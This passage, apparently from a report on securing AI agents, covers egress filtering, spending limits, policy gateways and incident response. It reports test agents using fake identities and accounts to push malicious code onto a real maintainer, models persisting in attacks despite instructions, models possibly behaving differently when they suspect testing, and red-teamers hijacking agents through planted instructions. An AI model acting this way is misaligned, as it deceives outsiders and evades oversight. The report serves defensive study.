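An ordinary egress filter can't apply this rule because the connection is encrypted and the filter can read only the site's name. The company has to apply the rule where the full address is readable, such as in the tool that uploads code for the assistant. If the assistant has an unrestricted command line, it could bypass that tool and upload the code directly, so the company would also need to block direct connections to GitHub. A credential broker could have much the same effect by using only tokens that the company issued.

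The company's logs would have been little help. They might show the assistant copying repositories, which it does routinely, but any record of the upload would be in the testers' account. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends alerts for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as reading a database and then immediately calling an outside service. Copying and then uploading is a logical sequence for an assistant that manages code, so the alert would need to include the destination account to be useful.

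This was a single test, and Help Net Security does not say how many attempts it took, but Mandiant has seen similar results. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* that testers in several engagements got inside a company and then had its authorised AI systems steal data and change policies. He has also seen systems where an attacker could change the sensitivity labels on data and so get past software meant to stop leaks. A rule about destinations should therefore not depend on a label or list that the agent can edit.

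### Fifty thousand dollars in under an hour

Mandiant's report also includes a case with no attacker. According to Help Net Security, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to a paid online service) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent disrupted live business transactions.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a blog post from a small company that runs AI agents, gives more detail from the same case. The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in a financial company's ledger, and it could read and change the billing databases. It came across a corrupted value, and the tool it used to reformat the record failed, but the agent kept trying to correct the record.

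Taking the figures as exactly 15,000 calls in 60 minutes:

15,000 calls ÷ 60 minutes = 250 calls per minute

$50,000 ÷ 15,000 calls ≈ $3.33 per call

250 × $3.33 ≈ $833 per minute

The real rate was slightly higher, since the agent made more calls in less time. The table shows estimates of what different hypothetical limits would have saved if every call cost the same.

| Limit | Calls made in the hour | Cost | Saving |
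|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | $50,000 | – |
| Alert, and a person stops the agent after 10 minutes | 2,500 | $8,333 | $41,667 |
| At most 10 calls per minute | 600 | $2,000 | $48,000 |
| At most $500 per task | 150 | $500 | $49,500 |

The spending limit alone would have stopped the agent after 36 seconds. The rate limit alone would have slowed its spending to $2,000 an hour, which would have continued until somebody noticed. With both limits, the agent would take 15 minutes to reach the $500 limit at 10 calls a minute, which gives a person time to look at the problem before the task stops.

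A spending limit has to work from a running count, because bills arrive too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS logs a call within minutes but shows its cost in the billing data a day later. AWS can block an account that exceeds its budget, but the block may take hours. The program that makes the agent's calls should therefore keep its own total and allow the next call only if:

amount already spent + highest possible cost of the next call ≤ limit

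The program has to use the highest possible cost because the price of a model's answer depends partly on its length, which nobody knows in advance. If the agent makes several calls at once, the program must set aside money for each before any of them starts.

Limits on individual requests can fail to stop costs that build up slowly. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, gives an example in which each turn of a conversation costs about $0.001 at first and $0.50 by the hundredth, because the model has to process a longer history. Each request stays within its limit, but many long sessions can together cost hundreds of dollars. A cap on the number of calls would not prevent this either, so the company also needs a cap on spending.

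An attacker can set off the same kind of loop on purpose. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a research agent read a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics. The agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on research depth and an automatic stop, it made one call, costing $0.02. Forcepoint chose the price and the maximum of 500 calls, so the demonstration does not show how large a real loss would be. The company had not yet seen this attack outside its own tests.

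A rate limit or spending limit might not have protected the accounting company's transactions, because a single wrong change can disrupt a live system. Churchill suggests that such an agent should only propose corrections, for a person or another check to apply.

### The UK test with open internet access

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It also turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure everything the models could do.

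AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent seems to have mistakenly believed that the project was connected to its task. It used fake identities to press for approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI has found no real-world harm.

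No agent tried to break out of its sandbox. In the most serious case, the agent created its own GitHub accounts, whose credentials AISI had not issued and could not revoke. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, because data was leaving through the Tor network. An ordinary connection to GitHub might not have triggered the alert. After the alert, AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

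The agents needed the internet only to download tools. A narrower rule could have allowed downloads from listed sites and blocked account creation, messages and uploads. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions outside the task during a test.

The incident shows that an agent can deceive outsiders to complete its task even when no one has told it to deceive anyone, and that an intact sandbox does not prevent this. It can't show how often ordinary agents would do the same, because the task was to attack a network, the filters were off, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

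One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because the runs influenced each other, 10 bad runs out of 122 does not mean each had an 8% chance of going wrong, even within the test. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but this is only modest reassurance because it is still checking its own past tests for incidents it may have missed.

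A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives a better comparison between models. It tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%.

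These rates apply only to cybersecurity challenges, and two of them are hard to interpret even there. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fake, so it might act differently with real ones. Mythos 5.1, a newer version of Mythos 5, attacked in only 0.3% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that their behaviour was being tested, which could explain much of the improvement.

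The study is more useful to companies as evidence about whether instructions stop an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the original incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its work, such as the fact that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even though it said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

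The instruction made a large difference, but a 12% failure rate is much too high for a company to rely on instructions alone. The rate might be lower if the instruction were in the agent's main prompt, where companies usually put such rules.

### NVIDIA's four recurring failures

NVIDIA has a team that attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of this work, covering simple coding tools and assistants that run all the time. When the team exploited an agent, it usually found the same four failures.

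| Failure | Kind | NVIDIA's main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people can give the agent instructions | Identity | Admit only authorised users, and match the agent's permissions to those of the user |
| The agent's tools can run any code | Device | Avoid command-line tools, or run them in isolation |
| Nothing limits outgoing connections | Device | Refuse every destination except those the task needs |
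| The agent can read passwords and tokens | Both | Keep them in a separate secrets manager, and issue short-lived tokens |

The identity failure in the first row was the most common. NVIDIA's testers found agents that held one employee's credentials but took instructions from anyone on the internal network. A colleague could use that employee's access just by asking the agent. Mandiant's March report describes a related problem, in which testers used an agent to get data that should have been available only from a company device.

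Restricting which commands an agent can run gives limited protection. A coding agent has to run tests and install software packages, and both can execute an attacker's code. An agent that can only edit files may still change a settings file that another program later runs. Criminals have already exploited this kind of weakness. In a case from Mandiant's September report, a coding assistant recommended a poisoned package to a developer, and the attacker used the package to steal GitHub tokens and spread malware through about 100 internal repositories.

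Egress control forced NVIDIA's testers to work through the agent instead of connecting to its machine directly, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. It did not protect the passwords and tokens the agent could read. The testers persuaded agents to reveal some of them in the chat window, which egress rules do not block. This is partly a device problem, because the secrets are in readable files or memory, and partly an identity problem, because an attacker can also use them elsewhere.

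NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how often each failure occurred, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own product. The findings are a good checklist, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely its own agents are to have these faults.

### Checking each action outside the model

The most common defence NVIDIA's testers encountered was an instruction to the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging its actions. The testers regularly got past both by making a harmful request look legitimate. NVIDIA recommends relying first on deterministic controls, which are fixed rules that always produce the same result for the same request. In August, SecurityBrief reported similar advice from Mandiant's consultants, who want companies to extend such controls to every environment where an agent operates.

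For the cases above, the rule would have to examine each action, its target and its amount. Suppose a company puts a gateway between its coding assistant and the assistant's tools. An upload would then go through four steps:

1. The assistant asks to upload a repository to a particular account.
2. The gateway pauses the request and notes the user, the agent, the action, the destination and the amount of data.
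3. A separate policy program compares these facts with the company's rules and answers "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person".
4. If the answer is "allow", the gateway acts as a credential broker and uploads the code.

The policy program doesn't read the conversation, so no one can get an exception by arguing for one. It also doesn't use the agent's justification for its actions, which can mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

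The rules might look like this for the three cases:

| Agent | Allowed targets | Limit on amount | Needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's code assistant | Accounts the company owns | The repositories named in the task | Publishing any code outside the company |
| The accounting agent | The ledger it is reconciling | $500 per task and 10 calls per minute | Changing a live billing record |
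| AISI's test agents | Listed download sites | A set volume of downloads | Any message or code sent to an outsider |

Bhushan, who designs systems of this kind, would add the task and the chain of people and programs that delegated it. Each handover should pass on the same authority or less. If an employee who can edit every repository asks for a fix in one of them, the agent should get access only to that one, and any second agent it calls should get no more. Bhushan points to AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation standard for the messages between a gateway and a policy program, as one building block. He offers no test results and does not explain how to turn an employee's loosely worded request into exact limits, which may be the hardest part.

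Fixed rules also can't block a harmful action that stays within the limits. The accounting agent could write a false figure in the correct ledger at a cost of $3. The company can require a person to approve ledger changes, provided they are rare enough to avoid approval fatigue.

The person approving a request also needs reliable information, so the request should show the destination and exact change recorded by the gateway, not the agent's description of them. Approval should also go through the company's sign-in system. In AISI's most serious case, the agent used a second fake account to endorse its own code, so a rule requiring approval from another account would have been easy to satisfy.

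### Delay and upkeep

Automatic checks add little delay, but human approval can add a lot. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls during a task, an automatic check takes 20 milliseconds, and 1% of the calls need a person who answers in five minutes:

automatic checks: 300 × 0.02 seconds = 6 seconds

human approval: 3 × 5 minutes = 15 minutes

An agent that works overnight might wait until morning for the same three answers. The company can reduce the delay by letting the agent continue with other parts of the task, or by approving similar changes in batches, though a large batch is harder to check.

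Upkeep is probably the larger burden. Somebody has to add new company accounts to the list of destinations, update the prices used to estimate spending, and raise the accounting agent's limit when it has more work at the end of the month. If they fall behind, the rules will block legitimate work, and employees will press for broad exceptions.

It may also be unclear who should monitor what agents spend. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high*, Forcepoint's Jyotika Singh says that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each API key, user and team. These make it easier to find out who is responsible for a sudden rise in spending, but give the company more limits to maintain.

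The company must also decide what happens when the policy program stops working. Elastic's hook script lets agents carry on if logging fails, and a company could do the same for low-risk actions such as running tests. It is safer to block code uploads and changes to billing records until the program is back, even though one outage would then halt those tasks for every agent in the company.

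## Device isolation and credential revocation compared in one worked incident

Rules that check each action can still let a harmful call through, and then somebody has to stop the agent. In this hypothetical case with illustrative numbers, a coding agent on a developer's laptop reads a planted instruction and starts copying customer files from the company's cloud storage. It makes 30 calls a minute from minute 0, using an access token that expires at minute 75.

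The security team gets an alert at minute 12. At minute 20, a responder decides the alert is real, tells the EDR software to isolate the laptop, and revokes the token. The isolation takes effect at minute 22. The revocation takes effect at minute 30, a plausible delay given the 15 minutes Microsoft allows for its own services.

### Counting the calls

One formula covers every version of the case:

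calls = rate × time until the credential stops working

A token stops working when it expires or when a revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. If the only copy is on the laptop, isolation also makes it useless, because the laptop can no longer reach the cloud service. The agent can then use the token for the shortest of the three times, which are 22, 30 and 75 minutes. At 30 calls per minute, it makes 30 × 22 = 660 calls.

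If an attacker has copied the token to another machine, isolating the laptop does not stop the attacker from using it. The table assumes that the attacker and the agent together make 30 calls a minute, and that the attacker alone keeps up that rate once the laptop is offline.

| Situation | Time until the credential stops working | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Token only on the laptop, laptop isolated | 22 minutes | 660 |
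| Token copied, laptop isolated but token not revoked | 75 minutes | 2,250 |
| Token copied and revoked | 30 minutes | 900 |
| 15-minute token copied, no refresh token, nobody notices | 15 minutes | 450 |
| Refresh token copied, laptop isolated but nothing revoked | No limit | No limit |

A responder who could use only one control would rarely know whether the token had been copied. Choosing revocation when the token was still on the laptop costs 240 extra calls (900 instead of 660). Choosing isolation when the token had left costs 1,350 (2,250 instead of 900). If *p* is the chance that someone copied the token, isolation alone gives fewer calls on average only when:

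660 + 1,590*p* < 900, so *p* < about 15%

The 15-minute token does better than either emergency measure, even though nobody has noticed the attack. Fifteen minutes is the shortest lifetime AWS allows for temporary credentials, according to its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. But the figure of 450 holds only if the attacker cannot get another token. CISA's *Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that an attacker who has stolen one token can probably steal the next.

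Suppose the hijacked agent sends the attacker a new 15-minute token every time it gets one. Isolating the laptop at minute 22 stops the agent from sending more, and the last stolen token, issued at minute 15, expires at minute 30. The total is 900 calls, the same as with revocation. Short token lifetimes therefore make isolation much more useful against copied tokens.

With a copied refresh token, the attacker doesn't need the laptop. At 30 calls a minute, an undetected thief would make 43,200 calls in a day. Revoking the refresh token ends the renewals but may leave the current access token working. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) says that Microsoft 365 access tokens cannot be revoked and must expire. That is right for many services, but not for those that support continuous access evaluation. Where tokens can't be revoked, an attacker who obtained a new 75-minute token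 at minute 29 could use it until minute 104, making 3,120 calls in total.

The number of calls is a better measure of the attacker's opportunity than of the harm. The bulk export from Cloudflare's Salesforce system took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, about the time this agent needs to make 100 calls. If the attacker takes the most valuable files first, stopping the agent at 660 calls instead of 900 may prevent very little harm.

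### Which control shortens which part of the time

The 30 minutes before revocation takes effect consist of 12 minutes to detect the attack, 8 to decide and 10 for the revocation to reach the service.

| Part of the time | Length in this case | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| First call to alert | 12 minutes | Monitoring of the device, sign-ins and cloud calls |
| Alert to decision | 8 minutes | Rules agreed in advance, or automatic action |
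| Decision to effect | 2 minutes for isolation, 10 for revocation | For revocation, a service that checks permissions on every call |
| Limit if nobody acts | 75 minutes | A shorter token that the attacker cannot renew |

Automatic action at minute 12 would remove the 8 minutes spent deciding, so isolation would take effect at minute 14, after 420 calls, and revocation at minute 22, after 660. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) suggests that organisations consider automatically isolating compromised devices, while still letting staff choose measures manually. A company has to arrange this before an attack. AWS's incident response service, for example, can contain threats automatically, but AWS's *Contain* says that customers must first enable this.

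A rate limit reduces the number of calls the attacker can make each minute. With a limit of 10 calls a minute, the attacker would have made 300 calls by minute 30, but the limit would also slow a legitimate agent with a large task.

### What revocation leaves running

At minute 30 the cloud service rejects the token, but the agent's process can still change or delete files on the isolated laptop. The laptop may also hold credentials for other services, such as a key for the company's code host, and these keep working until someone revokes them separately.

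Suppose at minute 18 the agent also started a cloud job that copies a whole storage folder to an outside account. The job has its own identity, so revoking the agent's token does not stop it, and the responder has to cancel it separately. AWS treats the removal of unauthorised resources as part of eradication, a separate stage after containment.

Suppose the attacker also used the copied token at minute 24 to create a new access key. The formula then applies to that key too. If the responder finds and disables it at minute 50, the attacker gets another 20 minutes, or 600 calls, and the total rises from 900 to 1,500. Microsoft's *Token theft playbook* tells responders to delete any credentials and devices that the attacker added before re-enabling the account. If the agent had stolen the issuer's signing key, as OpenAI's agents did, the company would also have to replace that key.

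Revocation also doesn't undo calls that have already succeeded. *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post from Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, recommends listing in advance which of an agent's actions can be undone. For example, staff can usually restore a database row but can't recall an email. The post is less convincing when it calls stopping an agent "a solved problem", because a responder who isolated this laptop promptly and did nothing else would still have allowed 2,250 calls.

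### Joining the device and cloud records

The responder now needs to know what the calls did and whether the token left the laptop. Answering both questions takes the EDR record and the cloud log together. The responder can join them in four steps:

1. Search the cloud log for the agent's session name, to find every call made with its credentials.
2. Sort those calls by source address, and compare the addresses with the one the laptop's network was using at the time.
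3. Convert both records to the same clock. Match each call from the laptop's address to a process that had a connection to the cloud service open at that moment.
4. Set aside the calls that have no match.

In the version of the case with a copied token, some of the joined entries might look like this:

| Minute | Laptop record | Cloud log | What the responder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A script started by the agent connects to the cloud service | The session reads a customer file, from the office address | The agent's script probably read the file |
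| 6 | The same script opens the saved token and connects to an unknown site | No related entry | The script may have sent the token away |
| 9 | No matching process | The session reads another file, from an unfamiliar address | Someone is probably using a copy |
| 18 | The script runs a command that starts a cloud job | The session starts job 4471, from the office address | Which job to cancel, and which script started it |
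| 24 | The laptop is isolated | The session creates an access key, from the unfamiliar address | The token was copied, and there is a new key to disable |

The entry for minute 3 relies on both records because neither is enough to identify both the file and who read it. Only the cloud log includes the file's name, but if the developer sometimes uses the same session, that log cannot show whether she or the agent read the file. The laptop's process tree points to the agent.

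The entry for minute 24 is stronger evidence because an isolated laptop cannot call the cloud service, so all 240 calls between minutes 22 and 30 must have come from somewhere else. Isolation can reveal a copied token but cannot rule one out, because if the calls stop, the attacker may just be waiting.

Each of the three matching details can mislead. Hundreds of employees may share an office's public address. An attacker could also relay calls through the laptop so that they appear to come from it, though the laptop's record should then contain the relaying process.

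Session names are unreliable if the agent can choose them, and in AWS the name can change when one role assumes another. AWS's source identity is a better label. A program sets it when assuming a role, and nobody can change it afterwards. It carries over to any further role the session assumes, so a responder can use it to find the agent's calls across several roles and deny them without affecting other users. A broker should set the source identity, as with session names.

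At thirty calls a minute, or one every two seconds, a five-second clock error can lead investigators to match a call to the wrong command. One connection may also carry dozens of calls. It is safer to match a group of calls to the period when a connection was open, then use a job number or filename to identify individual actions.

Microsoft's playbook includes a search that helps with the second step by listing a suspect user's first and last sign-in from each combination of address, device, location and application. The first appearance of an unfamiliar address gives a rough time for the theft. According to the playbook, some alerts have no entry in the sign-in log, so the responder should check the other logs too.

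NIST advises sending logs continuously to a small number of central servers. In this incident, that also leaves fewer logs at risk when the laptop is isolated. Isolation may stop the laptop from uploading its remaining logs, and the agent could still change them.

### Isolate first or revoke first

Official guidance does not settle whether to isolate the device or revoke credentials first. CISA's token guidance says to revoke a stolen token immediately. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by agencies in five countries, lists pre-emptive credential resets among the common mistakes. Its reason is that the intruder probably has other credentials and will switch to those or create more. It also warns against cleaning up affected machines before responders have saved the evidence on them.

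NIST gives isolating a device as an example of containment and disabling a breached account as an example of eradication, which comes later. Microsoft's playbook also mentions isolating the device first, during the investigation, and lists blocking the user among the later containment steps. Both arrangements favour isolating first, but neither document presents this order as strict, and Microsoft tells responders to consider the order for themselves.

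The case for waiting is weaker here than in the intrusions that the 2020 advisory describes. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) explains that defenders want a full picture before they act, so as not to alert the intruder, but that the intruder stays active in the meantime. At 30 calls a minute, the agent makes 300 calls during ten minutes of quiet observation. NIST warns that deliberate delay can be dangerous because an attacker may use it to gain more access. Kovrr adds that many agent incidents involve no attacker, only an agent with overly broad permissions, in which case there is nobody to alert.

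If the token is still on the laptop, isolating first is faster and prevents 240 calls. An agent that has lost its token but not its network connection receives an error message, and the model may respond by trying another credential. Isolating first prevents this if the model runs on the provider's servers, because the harness can't reach the model. Revoking first also achieves little if the agent can sign in again by itself.

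Isolation also helps preserve evidence, because the agent's process stays in memory and may contain the planted instruction or the address that received the token. CISA recommends saving a copy of the device's memory and disk. A responder who kills the process before making that copy may lose what was in memory. If the agent is deleting files, though, saving the files matters more than preserving the memory.

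Isolating a server requires an extra check for connections that are still open. A company that runs its agent on an AWS server might isolate the server by changing its security group, a set of firewall rules. AWS's *Source containment* warns that this blocks new connections but does not close existing ones, so the agent could keep making calls over a connection it had opened earlier.

Revoking first is better if the token has probably been copied. Isolating the laptop would not stop cloud calls made with the copy, and doing it first would delay revocation. Revocation also leaves the laptop as it was, so the responder can examine it afterwards. However, the attacker's next call will fail, which reveals that someone has noticed. The 2020 advisory suggests reducing an account's privileges when responders want to avoid this. Here, the responder could block access to customer files and prevent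 the attacker from creating keys while still allowing harmless calls, but an attacker who wanted those files would soon notice.

The disruption depends on who or what else uses the device or credential. Isolating the laptop takes one developer offline, while revoking the agent's own token may only require her to sign in again. If the agent uses a role shared with the company's build system, isolating the laptop first is more attractive, because revoking all of the role's sessions could stop every software release. On a shared build server where each agent has its own token, revoking the token first is more attractive, because isolating the server could interrupt other work. AWS's *Containment* includes service availability among its criteria for choosing a strategy, along with potential damage, evidence and the time a measure takes.

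The delay between the two steps matters more than their order. If each takes a minute to request, the second is a minute late, which allows at most 30 extra calls. Suppose instead that the responder isolates the laptop at minute 22, watches the cloud log for five minutes to see whether the calls stop, and only then requests revocation. The revocation takes effect at minute 37, after 1,110 calls instead of 900.

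A reasonable default is therefore to request isolation and revocation at the same time. A responder who has to choose should start with revocation if there is any sign that the credentials were copied, such as an unfamiliar source address, and otherwise with isolation. The next steps are to save the laptop's memory, end the agent's processes, cancel its cloud jobs and search for accounts and keys it created. The developer should get new credentials only on a clean machine.

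### Controls against the three situations

In the worked case, the agent runs on a laptop that the company monitors. If it ran in a vendor's cloud, the company would have no device to isolate. Unless the vendor stopped it sooner, the agent would make 900 calls before revocation took effect, whether or not anyone had copied the token. The table at the end compares the main controls in these two situations and in the third, where an attacker uses a copied token on their own machine.

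Some entries depend on how the company sets up the control. McKerchar points out that a hijacked agent can defeat a simple credential broker if it can choose the web address, because the broker may attach the credential to a request to the attacker's server. He recommends tools with fixed destinations that let the agent fill in only a few details. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a similar layer between agents and their tools that checks and records each interaction, but the prototype demonstrates only some of the design's mechanisms.

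To make credentials harder to copy from a device, Microsoft recommends Credential Guard on Windows, which protects sign-in secrets in memory, and hardware-bound keys on Macs.

| Control | Agent on a monitored laptop | Agent in a vendor's cloud | Copied token on the attacker's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR monitoring | Records processes, files and connections | None, unless the vendor shares its records | May record the theft, but not the later use |
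| Sandbox | Limits access to files and sometimes to the network | Depends on the vendor | No effect after the theft |
| Egress control | Blocks unlisted destinations | Depends on the vendor | No effect after the theft |
| Device isolation | Stops cloud calls, but not local damage | Not available to the customer | No effect |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the harm in cloud services | Same | Same |
| Short-lived token | Little effect while the agent can renew it | Same | Ends access at expiry, unless the attacker can renew it |
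| Token tied to a protected key | No effect, because the agent can use the key | Same | Service refuses the token |
| Approved source addresses | No effect from an approved network | No effect if the vendor's addresses are approved | Service refuses calls from other addresses |
| Broker with fixed destinations | Keeps the credential from the agent and limits its calls | Same, if all calls must use it | Prevents the theft, but no effect on a token already copied |
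| Cloud audit log | Records the calls, but not their cause | Same | Records the calls and the unfamiliar address |
| Revocation | Stops cloud calls, but not local damage | Stops calls to the customer's services | Stops the calls once it takes effect |
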